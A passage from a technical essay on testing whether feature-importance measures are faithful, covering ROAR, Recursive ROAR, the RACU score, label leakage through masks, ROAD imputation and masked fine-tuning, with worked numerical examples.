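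With 20 percent of the tokens masked, ROAR also masks "liked", but only because no other token scores between 0.04 and 0.05. Other tokens can easily exceed a score this small. If five of them scored 0.045 each, "liked" would rank seventh, and ROAR would not mask it until it masked 70 percent of the tokens.

The table shows the retrained classifiers' accuracy in that case, in percent, assuming that they get every review right as long as one of the two words remains and otherwise guess between two equally common labels.

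| Tokens masked | Random order | ROAR with the leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 99 | 100 |
| 60% | 83 | 100 |
| 70% | 77 | 50 |

From 20 to 60 percent, masking by the ranking does worse than random masking, even though every score is correct. Random masking sometimes removes both words, in a third of the reviews at 60 percent, while masking by the ranking leaves "liked" in every review.

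The same problem arises if the original classifier ignores "liked", like the decision stump that uses only one of two equally good features. Comprehensiveness reruns the same classifier, so it would then give "great" full credit, but ROAR would not.

For models that explicitly select features, such as a linear model with a penalty that sets some weights to zero, Hooker and colleagues suggested masking the ignored inputs before retraining so that the new model can't start using them. That would work here if someone already knew that the classifier ignored "liked". But with a neural network, people use importance measures to find out which inputs the model ignores.

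*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead uses redundancy to test the importance measure. If two features carry essentially the same information, their scores should be interchangeable, and the scores should change less and less as the features become more alike. But unequal scores can be correct, since a classifier may use only one of the two features. Nearly equal scores don't solve ROAR's problem either, as the leave-one-out scores of "great" and "liked" show.

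### Recomputing the scores after each round

Madsen and colleagues proposed Recursive ROAR in the paper on text classifiers that they published in 2022. It updates the ranking whenever the model has had a chance to switch to other evidence:

1. Train a model on the original texts and record its performance on the test set.
2. Use the importance measure to score every token in the dataset, including the training texts.
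3. Replace the top 10 percent of tokens in each text with the mask token.
4. Train a new model of the same design on the masked texts, and measure its performance on the masked test set.
5. Compute the importance scores again, using the new model and the masked texts.
6. Keep the old masks, and mask the highest-scoring tokens among those that remain, up to 20 percent of the original text.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 in steps of 10 percent until every token is masked.
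8. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens, and compare the two performance curves.

If the curve for the importance measure lies below the random curve, Madsen and colleagues count the measure as faithful.

In the running example, the first round masks "great". Without "great", the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.90, and without "liked" as well it gives 0.50. The leave-one-out score of "liked" is now 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, ten times its original score of 0.04. (These are the original classifier's probabilities. A retrained classifier would have its own, but it would probably depend on "liked" at least as much.) "Liked" now ranks above the five tokens that had outranked it with scores of 0.045. The second round therefore masks "liked", and accuracy falls to 50 percent with only 20 percent of the tokens masked.

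Each round has to keep the masks from earlier rounds. If it started again from the complete texts, "great" would return when "liked" was masked, and the model could still rely on whichever of the two words was left.

Recursive feature elimination, an older technique for choosing a model's inputs, has a similar loop. Hooker and colleagues noted that it doesn't scale to large inputs because it requires retraining after each pixel is removed. They also saw it as a way to estimate importance, whereas ROAR evaluates estimates from other methods. Recursive ROAR uses the loop but removes a tenth of the text at a time and computes each new ranking with the measure being tested.

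In Recursive ROAR, only the first round uses importance scores for the original model. Each later round uses scores for the latest retrained model, so a low curve shows that the importance measure repeatedly identified what a series of models relied on. This helps in deciding whether a measure such as integrated gradients works on RoBERTa models trained for a given task, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular explanation of the original model was right.

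### A check with a known answer

Madsen and colleagues tested recursive ROAR on Hooker and colleagues' synthetic problem, in which four of 16 features are informative. The recursive curve matched the ground truth, but plain ROAR's curve did not.

A version with four features shows how a fixed ranking can go wrong:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{z}{20} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta, \qquad x_4 = \eta$$

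As before, z is the signal, η is noise that all the features share, and the label is whether z is positive. Many sets of weights recover z exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 9.1, 1.8, −5.5 and −5.5. Least squares gives roughly these weights if every feature also has a little noise of its own. Ranking the features by the size of their weights puts x₁ first and x₂ last. The weight on x₂ is small because x₁ already supplies the same signal.

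Once x₁ is gone, the best weights for the other three features are 20, −10 and −10. Now x₂ has the largest weight, and a recomputed ranking masks it next. The fixed ranking masks x₃ and x₄ first. These are the accuracies after refitting the model, in percent:

| Features masked | Informative features first | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
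| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The recursive curve is identical to the curve for the correct order. With plain ROAR, accuracy stays at 100 percent for one more step, because 20x₂ − 20x₄ still equals z.

A single linear problem is weak evidence about neural networks that read text. Refitting a linear model by least squares gives the best solution for the remaining features, but a retrained neural network may reach different solutions depending on its random seed. A linear model also has the same weights for every data point, so the procedure masks the same features in all of them. In text, it masks different words in each document, and which words are masked can reveal the label to the next model.

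Even with recursion, a ranking scores well on the synthetic problem by identifying informative features, not the features the first model uses. In the four-feature version, the first model gives x₃ three times as much weight as x₂, so the ranking that did badly under ROAR describes that model correctly.

### Two ablations on text

Madsen and colleagues also compared the two versions on Diabetes, a dataset of hospital records where the task is to make a diagnosis. The gradient counted as faithful under Recursive ROAR but not under plain ROAR. Redundancy is a natural explanation, since these records are long and, as Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2024, contain many redundancies. A record might mention insulin, high blood sugar and the diagnosis itself, each more than once. If only a few of these mentions are masked, a retrained model can still use the rest to make the diagnosis.

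Song and colleagues remarked that Hooker and colleagues had raised the problem of redundancy without observing it in practice. Diabetes looks like a case of it. But recursive ROAR also takes most of its importance scores from models trained on masked text, and the gradient may work better on those models. Madsen and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2024 for the gradient's higher scores on models that they had trained to cope with missing words. The comparison on Diabetes can't separate this effect from redundancy.

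Step size also matters. When the procedure masks 10 percent of a text at once, it picks all those tokens from the same ranking, as plain ROAR does, so two redundant words can still obscure each other's importance within a step. Madsen and colleagues therefore tried masking one token at a time and recomputing the scores after each one.

They tested gradient attribution for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions about them. Accuracy fell to 30 percent when they masked ten tokens recursively, but was still 65 percent when they masked about 30 tokens in a single step. Always giving the most common answer would get about 18 percent, so masking the ten recursively chosen tokens removed most of the information the model could use, while masking three times as many from one ranking did not.

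This suggests that Recursive ROAR with steps of 10 percent can make a measure look considerably less faithful than it is. Smaller steps would address this, but removing one token at a time from a 300-token story would take about 300 rounds of retraining. Scores are comparable only if researchers used the same step size, and even then a 10 percent step removes about 30 tokens from such a story but only two from a 20-token sentence.

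### From two curves to one number

Recursive ROAR produces a curve for each combination of model, dataset and measure. To make the curves easier to compare, Madsen and colleagues summarize each one as the relative area between curves, or RACU. (The published abstract calls it "area-between-curves", or ABC.)

Let x₀, …, x_I be the masked shares, from 0 to 1. At share x_i, let r_i be the performance after random masking and e_i the performance after masking by importance. When every token is masked, both curves end at the same value, r_I. Then

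$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\left[(r_i-e_i)+(r_{i+1}-e_{i+1})\right]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\left[(r_i-r_I)+(r_{i+1}-r_I)\right]}$$

The numerator is the area between the two curves, with straight lines joining the measured points. The denominator is the area for an ideal measure, whose curve would drop to the fully masked performance immediately. Here is an invented example with five points:

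| Tokens masked | Random | Explanation | Random − explanation | Random − fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last points get half weight because each borders only one interval. The area between the curves is 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.125. The ideal area is 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.2375. RACU is 0.125 / 0.2375 = 52.6 percent.

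No real measure could score 100 percent in this example, because every curve starts at 0.90, before anything is masked. A measure that reached 0.50 at the first step would score 78.9 percent. Smaller steps would bring that score closer to 100 percent.

RACU is negative if the explanation curve lies mostly above the random one. If the explanation's values at the three middle points were 0.88, 0.82 and 0.70, the area would be −0.0375 and RACU would be −15.8 percent. Either the measure would have masked words that were less useful than those masked at random, or its choice of words would have revealed the label. RACU can also be zero when a measure does better than random masking at some points and worse at others. With middle values of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, it does better early on and worse by the same margin later, so the two areas cancel.

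Scores can also exceed 100 percent. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues pointed out that the denominator is an upper limit only for absolute measures. Masking by a signed measure can remove the evidence for the correct label and leave the evidence against it, which pushes the model below its fully masked performance. In their later tests, which used recursion without retraining, signed leave-one-out got a RACU of 171 percent on the film-review sentences in SST-2. They therefore also reported ACU, the area before division, which was 51.6 percent. Retraining should make such scores less likely, because a new model can learn what the remaining evidence means.

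### When the fully masked score stays high

Dividing by the ideal area becomes unreliable if masking everything barely lowers the model's performance. Suppose 85 percent of the texts have the same label and the random curve runs 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85. The ideal area is 0.029. If the explanation curve is 0.01 lower at each of the three middle points, RACU is 26 percent, whereas the same difference would give 3 percent in the earlier example. A difference this small could easily come from the random seeds used in training.

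The gap between unmasked and fully masked performance varies a lot between datasets. In Madsen and colleagues' 2024 tests of the smaller RoBERTa model, accuracy on unmasked BoolQ was 80 percent, while always giving the more common answer scores 62 percent. On bAbI-1, a simpler set of artificial stories, the corresponding figures were 100 and 15 percent. When the input is a pair of texts, Madsen and colleagues mask only the first, so an SNLI classifier that has lost the whole premise can still guess from the hypothesis.

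Researchers can repeat the training with several seeds to see how much the scores vary. Madsen and colleagues (2024) reprint some of their Recursive ROAR results with 95 percent confidence intervals. On SST-2, input times gradient scored 18.6 percent (interval 14.0 to 22.7), so even a clearly positive score can be uncertain by several points.

### What RACU leaves out

Two measures with the same RACU can be good at different things. If the explanation's three middle values in the first example were 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, the differences from the random curve would still add up to 0.50 (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15), and RACU would still be 52.6 percent. But the original measure lowered performance more with the first quarter of the tokens, while the new one removed all the useful evidence by the halfway point. RACU doesn't distinguish them, although someone who plans to show users only the five most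 important words should prefer the original.

RACU also depends on how concentrated the evidence is. If a label depends on two words, masking the words a good measure ranks highest can lower performance almost at once, but if it depends on the tone of a whole page, much of the page must be masked first, even with a perfect ranking. When absolute measures reached about 90 percent on Diabetes and bAbI-2, Madsen and colleagues (2024) took the scores as a sign that only a few words are critical for the predictions, and suggested that this might be a weakness of the datasets as benchmarks.

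I think the published abstract is too optimistic in recommending RACU for comparisons across papers, models and tasks. The denominator adjusts for the random curve and for fully masked performance, but not for how concentrated the evidence is or how large the masking steps are. RACU is safer for comparing measures on one model design and one dataset, preferably alongside the curves. Song and colleagues likewise warn against ranking attribution methods by ROAR scores alone.

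### The cost of recursion

Plain ROAR already takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper on attribution for images, compared eight methods at five levels of erasure with three training runs each, which meant training 120 networks for a single dataset. This would have taken too much compute on ImageNet, so the experiments used the much smaller CIFAR-10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but notes that researchers have applied it only at small scale because of the compute it requires.

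Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets, using a BiLSTM with attention and RoBERTa. With steps of 10 percent, each curve requires ten retrained models. For a network that supports all four measures, the four curves and the random baseline require 50 models per dataset, or 400 across all eight. Using five seeds brings the total to 2,000.

With ten steps, plain ROAR and Recursive ROAR need the same number of models. Plain ROAR's models can all be trained at the same time, given enough hardware, but in Recursive ROAR each model can be trained only after the scores have been computed from the previous one. Scoring also takes ten times as much computation in Recursive ROAR, because every text is scored again in each round. SNLI has about 550,000 training texts in Madsen and colleagues' split. The gradient needs one backward pass per text, so a single curve takes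 about 5.5 million passes over ten rounds. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 275 million.

Measures that rerun the model for every word need even more computation. Leave-one-out tests only the tokens that remain unmasked, but ten rounds still require 5.5 model runs for each token in the text. The Recursive ROAR results that Madsen and colleagues reprinted in 2024 include no scores for leave-one-out.

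SHAP, a popular method that estimates each word's Shapley value from the model's output on many combinations of words, would have taken too much compute to include. With 1,000 combinations per text, one curve on SNLI would require about 5.5 billion runs of the model. Large language models such as T5 also required too much compute, because even when the importance measure takes little compute, ROAR requires training the model again for every 10 percent of masking, every measure and every seed.

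Zhou and Shah's beam search avoids the retraining by building the recursion into the importance measure. Madsen and colleagues described it in 2024 as a recursive version of leave-one-out, and didn't need to recompute its rankings between rounds. But with a beam of ten, it takes up to 4,000 model runs for a sentence of 20 tokens and up to 40 million for a medical record of 2,000 tokens. Madsen and colleagues left it out for the four datasets with the longest texts.

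## Label leakage, mask shape and the retrained model

Recomputing the importance scores helps with redundant evidence, but retraining on masked data creates another problem. The choice of which words to mask can reveal the class, and the retrained model can learn to use this clue. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage, and others call it label leakage.

### How the word "and" gives the label away

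Madsen and colleagues computed every importance score for the true label, even when the model had predicted a different one. If they had used the predicted label, the results would have depended partly on how often the classifier was right. When a model wrongly classifies a review as positive, the scores for "positive" pick out the words that led to the error, and masking those words would help the next model.

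But using the true label can leak it into the masked data, as Madsen and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, so that a classifier using only this word gets 60 percent of reviews right. For example, 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones might contain it. An importance measure may give "and" a high score in the positive reviews, where it supports the true label, and a low score in the negative ones. ROAR then masks it in the 60 positive reviews and leaves it in the 40 negative ones, so every review that still contains "and" is negative.

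A retrained classifier that checks only for "and" labels those 40 reviews correctly. It labels the other 160 positive, which is correct for 100 of them, so its accuracy is 70 percent. If it can also detect from the surrounding words that a mask token has replaced "and", it correctly labels 60 of the positive reviews too. Labeling the remaining 100 reviews negative then raises its accuracy to 80 percent, so masking an informative word has made the task easier. The same thing happens in Cai and colleagues' example of the vertical stroke, which ROAR erases from the 1s but leaves in the 7s.

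Recursion can remove some of this leakage. In the masked data, "and" is strong evidence for the negative class, so a faithful measure now gives it a high score in the 40 negative reviews, and the next round masks it there. A classifier that recognizes the gaps is then back at 60 percent, while one that doesn't is at 50 percent. Madsen and colleagues admit that recursion often won't work this well, because the measure may not be faithful or may not rank "and" near the top in every review. Each round also masks many other words, and their masks can leak the label again.

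Accuracy shouldn't rise when a procedure removes more information, so a rising curve is a sign of leakage. Madsen and colleagues saw the clearest rise with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where accuracy increased slightly with 60 percent of tokens masked. When they masked one token at a time, accuracy for integrated gradients rose after the second token. Leakage may be easy here because the answers in these stories are places. If the answer is "kitchen" and the procedure masks every mention of the kitchen, the retrained model can infer the answer from which room is missing.

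A small rise could also be noise, since RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked bAbI-3 averaged 81 percent with a 95 percent interval from 61 to 88. Plain ROAR showed signs of leakage too, on SNLI with the BiLSTM and on the bAbI tasks with RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that most cases involved bAbI, which is artificial. But leakage may only make a curve fall more slowly, which is much harder to notice than a rise, and even a rise can't be seen in a summary such as RACU.

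### Whether leakage can flatter a measure

Madsen and colleagues say that leakage can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. This is right for the test they use, which erases the top-ranked words and retrains the model. Leakage gives the retrained model extra information, so its accuracy falls less than it would without leakage. Random masking doesn't depend on the label and so leaks nothing, which means that a measure that beats it does so despite any leakage.

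Comparisons between measures are less reliable, because a less faithful measure that leaks little may score better than a faithful one that leaks a lot.

Without retraining, label leakage can lower accuracy instead of raising it. The original classifier still treats "and" as a sign of a positive review. If it treats a masked "and" like a missing one, then after the first round of masking it calls the 40 negative reviews that contain "and" positive and all the others negative. It is right about only 60 of 200 reviews, or 30 percent. The masks that raise a retrained classifier's accuracy to 70 or 80 percent lower the original classifier's accuracy to well below chance, and this drop counts as evidence that the importance measure is faithful.

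Leakage also inflates a measure's result when the test keeps the top-ranked features, erases the rest, and checks how well the remaining features predict the true label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that a few features selected by scores computed for the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does. This happens because such scores rank evidence against the label last, so the test erases it. In their example, a hospital's discharge summary contains the words "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the patient's apparent risk of readmission from 55 to 80 percent.

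They tested seven common measures on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, scoring the selected features with a single model trained on randomly masked inputs. On all three datasets, the model did better with only the top features from many of the measures than with all the features.

Errors in the scoring model could have the same effect. Jethani and colleagues checked this with two measures of their own, which never use the true label and so can't score higher than the complete input if the scoring model is perfect. These measures scored slightly higher than the complete input on two datasets, but by less than the other measures did. Leakage therefore probably explains most of the excess.

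When the scores are computed for the predicted label, as in ERASER, the masks depend only on the input, so they can't add information about the true label that the input didn't already contain. But a retrained model may still be able to infer the original model's predictions from the masks. RoBERTa gets 91 percent of SNLI right, so a retrained model that can recover its predictions can also reach 91 percent, even if no useful words are left.

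In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call an explanation "encoding" if it predicts the label better than the values of the selected features allow. EVAL-X, introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), was meant to detect explanations that encode the prediction. It flags an explanation if accuracy is more than 10 percent below the level for full reviews. Hsia and colleagues' highlights, which only repeated the prediction, passed this check with 83.7 percent accuracy even at ten words per review.

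### What the mask alone reveals

In the "and" example, part of the leak comes from the words that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the mask alone can leak the label. For example, a classifier might have to determine whether an object is on the left or right side of a picture. A good importance measure highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The retrained classifier can then get the right answer from the position of the grey patch.

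Rong and colleagues analysed this using mutual information. I(x; C) is the average number of bits of information that the input x provides about the class C. For two equally common classes, it sets limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Half a bit, for example, means an accuracy between 75 and 89 percent. If M is the mask and x′ is the picture after erasure, then

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

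The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. ROAR is supposed to measure the features term, which is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The mask term is the information in the mask alone. The mitigator is the information that the mask adds once the altered picture is known. If every erased pixel has the same grey value, the mask is visible in the picture, so the mitigator is zero and the mask term counts in full.

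In the left-or-right task, suppose erasing the object leaves only a uniform background. The features term is then 0 bits and the mask term is 1 bit. With a grey patch, the total is 1 bit, so a retrained classifier can be right every time even though the object is gone. If the replacement hid the mask perfectly, the mitigator would also be 1 bit, so the total would be 0 and the classifier could only guess.

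A mask token shows where input was removed as clearly as a grey pixel does, so the mitigator is also zero in Recursive ROAR. This supports Madsen and colleagues' claim that leakage can only raise a retrained model's accuracy.

To find out how much a real mask reveals, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel colors. The masks came from eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three ways of averaging each. Accuracy reached almost 80 percent with masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, compared with about 85 percent for complete images and 10 percent for guessing. They also trained a small network to identify the erased pixels in images where a fixed value had replaced them, and it made almost no mistakes.

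An attribution method that traces objects well can do badly under ROAR because the retrained model can infer the class from the shape of the mask. When Rong and colleagues erased pixels using SmoothGrad with integrated gradients and retrained the model, accuracy was 74.94 percent with a tenth of the pixels erased and 74.95 percent with half erased. Much of that accuracy could have come from the masks.

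### Hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues' solution is to fill the gaps so that the mask is hard to see. Their method, called noisy linear imputation, replaces each erased pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbors}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors}\right)$$

Suppose three direct neighbors have a brightness of 100 and the fourth has 160, while two diagonal neighbors have 100 and two have 160. The filled value is 460/6 + 520/12 = 120. When neighboring pixels are also missing, their values are unknowns, and the computer solves all the equations together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognize pixels that are exact averages of their neighbors.

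The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), doesn't retrain the model, so it also avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained.

They ranked the eight measures by erasing the most important pixels first and, separately, by erasing the least important first, as Keep And Retrain does. They also compared rankings with and without retraining. The table shows the Spearman correlations between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

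| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed value | CIFAR-10, linear | Food-101, fixed value | Food-101, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most vs least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained vs not, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained vs not, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

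With linear imputation, retraining made little difference to the rankings on either dataset. Evaluating one measure on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, which skips retraining, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

The choice of replacement also changed which of the four versions of integrated gradients ranked best on CIFAR-10. With a fixed value, SmoothGrad ranked last when the most important pixels were replaced first, but best when the least important were. With linear imputation, it ranked best in both orders. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did very well in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, took the last two places.

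The evidence for consistency between the two orders is weaker. On Food-101, which has larger photographs, linear imputation without retraining lowered the correlation between ROAD's two rankings from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the measures' curves were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the order. They also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one measure may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

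Another of their results casts doubt on leakage as the main cause of the inconsistency. They also filled the gaps with a generative neural network, which hid the mask even better than linear imputation did. If leakage were the main cause, the rankings should have been at least as consistent as with linear imputation. But on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it. The generative network sometimes added new patterns, such as markings on a dog, which may have caused other inconsistencies.

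Linear imputation has no obvious counterpart for text, because the average of two neighboring words isn't a word. A language model could fill in the masked words, but it might restore the evidence that masking was meant to remove.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead plants a known cue in images, then replaces the highlighted pixels with those from the clean originals. Because the restored pixels are real, the benchmark's designers expect the mask to leak almost nothing. But like other tests with planted cues, this one applies to models trained on altered data.

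### Blurring a map improves its score

ROAD hides the mask, but the importance measure still determines which pixels are erased, and the shape of the erased area affects how much damage the erasure does. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues tested the effect of shape by changing attribution maps in ways that couldn't add information about the model.

Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem saying that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let A be an attribution map, X the image, and Z the combination of network and importance measure that produced the map. If Ã is a blurred copy of A, and the blurring uses nothing except the map itself, then

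$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

For any given image, then, the blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original map, but the inequality doesn't limit how much blurring can change a ROAR score.

Song and colleagues show how the two can differ with a two-pixel example in which the first pixel gives the label. The model relies on the first pixel half the time, which produces the map (2, 1), and on the second pixel the other half, which produces (1, 2). The map therefore contains one bit of information about the model. After ROAR erases the higher-scoring pixel, the best new classifier is right half the time in the first case and every time in the second, or 75 percent on average.

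Replacing each map with the sum of its two scores, followed by that sum minus 0.1, turns both maps into (3, 2.9). The new map contains no information about the model, but ROAR now always erases the first pixel, so accuracy falls to 50 percent and the ROAR score improves.

Song and colleagues checked whether this happens with real images by blurring attribution maps with either a Gaussian filter, which averages nearby values, or max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. They used nine kinds of map, including baselines, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), and erased 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels. That gave 81 comparisons for each filter and test. The table shows how often blurring lowered the average accuracy, which counts as an improvement.

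| Test | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, which takes its scores from a coarse inner layer of the network. Its maps are already smooth, and blurring them had no consistent effect.

Some of the improvement may come from a better ranking. If a map contains pixel-level noise, averaging nearby attribution scores can help it rank the right region first, even though blurring adds no information. The inequality limits the information in the map, but ROAR uses only the ranking. Better ROAR scores after blurring therefore don't prove that the blurred ranking is less faithful, but they do show that ROAR doesn't measure how much the map reveals about the model.

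Random erasure gives clearer evidence, since it uses no information about the model at all. Song and colleagues erased either scattered pixels or a single rectangle from the CUB-200 photographs, both chosen at random. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent:

| Pixels erased | Random pixels | One random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
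| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

At 90 percent, the random block beats random pixels by almost 57 points. An importance measure that had produced this block would have had an excellent ROAR score. So a measure's large lead over scattered random pixels is much weaker evidence than it looks that the measure has found what the network uses. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad-Squared with the gradient led random erasure by about 26 points on Birdsnap, another bird photo dataset. The network and training differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but mask shape alone could plausibly produce a lead of that size.

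Neighboring pixels are usually similar, which explains why erasing scattered pixels does so little harm. Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbors in CIFAR-10. A network can largely infer an isolated missing pixel from the pixels around it, but not the middle of a large block. Linear imputation likewise restores isolated pixels well but fills a large gap with a smooth blur, so ROAD may well favor blocks too.

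Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of the masks, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and is lower for smoother masks. For example, a two-by-two block of erased pixels shares eight edges with unerased pixels, compared with 16 for four isolated erased pixels. When they compared the importance measures without blurring, total variation explained between 82 and 95 percent of the differences in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels erased. They recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores.

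### Two distortions that can cancel

Under ROAR, label leakage makes an importance measure look worse by raising the retrained model's accuracy, while block-shaped masks make it look better by lowering that accuracy. A single mask can have both effects. For example, a mask that covers a whole bird removes a large block of evidence, but its outline may reveal the species. An ordinary ROAR score can't show how large either effect is.

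A classifier trained only on masks, like Rong and colleagues', shows how much information about the class the masks could leak. To measure the effect of shape, researchers could shuffle the masks so that each image gets one made for another image. This would preserve the masks' shapes but break their link with the class. If an attribution measure scores better with its original masks than with the shuffled ones, the original masks must contain something specific to each image.

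Song and colleagues experimented only on images and left open how mask shape affects tests on text. Unlike a neighboring pixel, a neighboring word is rarely a good substitute for a missing one. But models such as RoBERTa learn during pretraining to guess masked words from context, which is probably easier when the words on either side are intact. A continuous span would then be more harmful than scattered masks, as with images.

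But the effect also depends on where the evidence is. In the ten-token review used earlier, "great" is the fourth token and "liked" is the eighth, and a classifier needs only one of them. Masking five random tokens removes both words in 22 percent of cases. Masking five consecutive tokens removes both in only one of the six possible positions, or 17 percent of cases. If the words were the seventh and eighth tokens, three of the six spans would cover both, or 50 percent. A continuous span is therefore slightly less likely than random masking to remove both words when they are far apart, and more than twice as likely when they are adjacent. Long medical records may contain both patterns, with the same diagnosis repeated pages apart and several related symptoms in a single sentence.

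## Training one model to accept masked input

Comprehensiveness reruns a model that may never have been trained on masked text, while ROAR and Recursive ROAR train a new model for each proportion of the input masked. A third option is to train one model to handle masked input and use it for both the task and every faithfulness test. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues did this with masked fine-tuning, their extension of Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training, and called the result a "faithfulness measurable model".

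### Masked fine-tuning

Developers take a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa and fine-tune it on labeled examples of their task. Masked fine-tuning changes only this last stage:

1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch whole.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent, with all rates equally likely.
3. Replace each token in that text with the mask token, with a probability equal to the rate.
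4. Train on the whole batch, keeping the original labels.
5. After each pass through the training data, measure performance on two copies of the validation set, one whole and one masked in the same way. Keep the version of the model that does best.

Madsen and colleagues put whole and masked texts in the same batch because switching between them from one step to the next can make training unstable.

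Drawing the rate first means that for a text of T tokens, every number of masks from 0 to T is equally likely:

$$P(k \text{ masks}) = \int_0^1 \binom{T}{k} r^k (1-r)^{T-k}\,dr = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

A masked copy of a ten-token review has a 1 in 11 chance of containing any given number of masks from zero to ten, so the model is trained on every level of masking that an erasure test uses. It can't be trained on every combination of masked tokens, because there are far too many ways to place even 30 masks in a 300-token text. It therefore has to generalize from random masks to masks based on an importance measure.

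### Recursive masking without retraining

The test follows the steps of Recursive ROAR but uses the same model in every round instead of training a new one. Researchers still have to recompute the scores, because redundant words can hide each other's importance in a fixed model too.

Because the model never trains on masks chosen by an importance measure, it can't learn to infer the label from those masks. But the importance scores are still computed for the true label, so masking by a signed measure can push the model towards the wrong answer.

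Testing a fixed model takes much less computing time than Recursive ROAR. On one V100, an older data-centre graphics chip, fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SNLI took about five hours. Computing the gradient scores for the test took six minutes, and measuring performance on the masked texts took one minute. Recursive ROAR would need about 50 hours of training for the same curve if each retraining took as long as the original fine-tuning. The test on a fixed model also scores only the 9,824 test texts, not the training texts.

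Some importance measures are still slow to compute. Leave-one-out took about 25 hours on the 25,000 film reviews in the IMDB test set. Masked fine-tuning can also take up to about twice as many passes through the training data as ordinary fine-tuning.

With a fixed model, a developer can also test a single explanation by masking the top-ranked words in one customer's review, measuring how far the probability drops, and comparing that drop with the drop from random masks on the same review. ROAR can't do this because it measures accuracy over a whole dataset with models that the customer never used.

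### Checking accuracy at both ends

Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 classification datasets, with two sizes of RoBERTa and five random seeds. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with training only on masked texts.

On unmasked texts, masked fine-tuning did as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly better on some tasks. Training only on masked texts lowered performance and often failed to converge, so the unmasked half of each batch is necessary.

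They also masked every token. This leaves only the length of the text, plus the second text if the task has one, so a model should do at least as well as the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer. On BoolQ, that baseline is right 62 percent of the time. A model that had never learned to handle a fully masked text might always give the other answer and be right only 38 percent of the time. In this test, models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below the baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning reached it.

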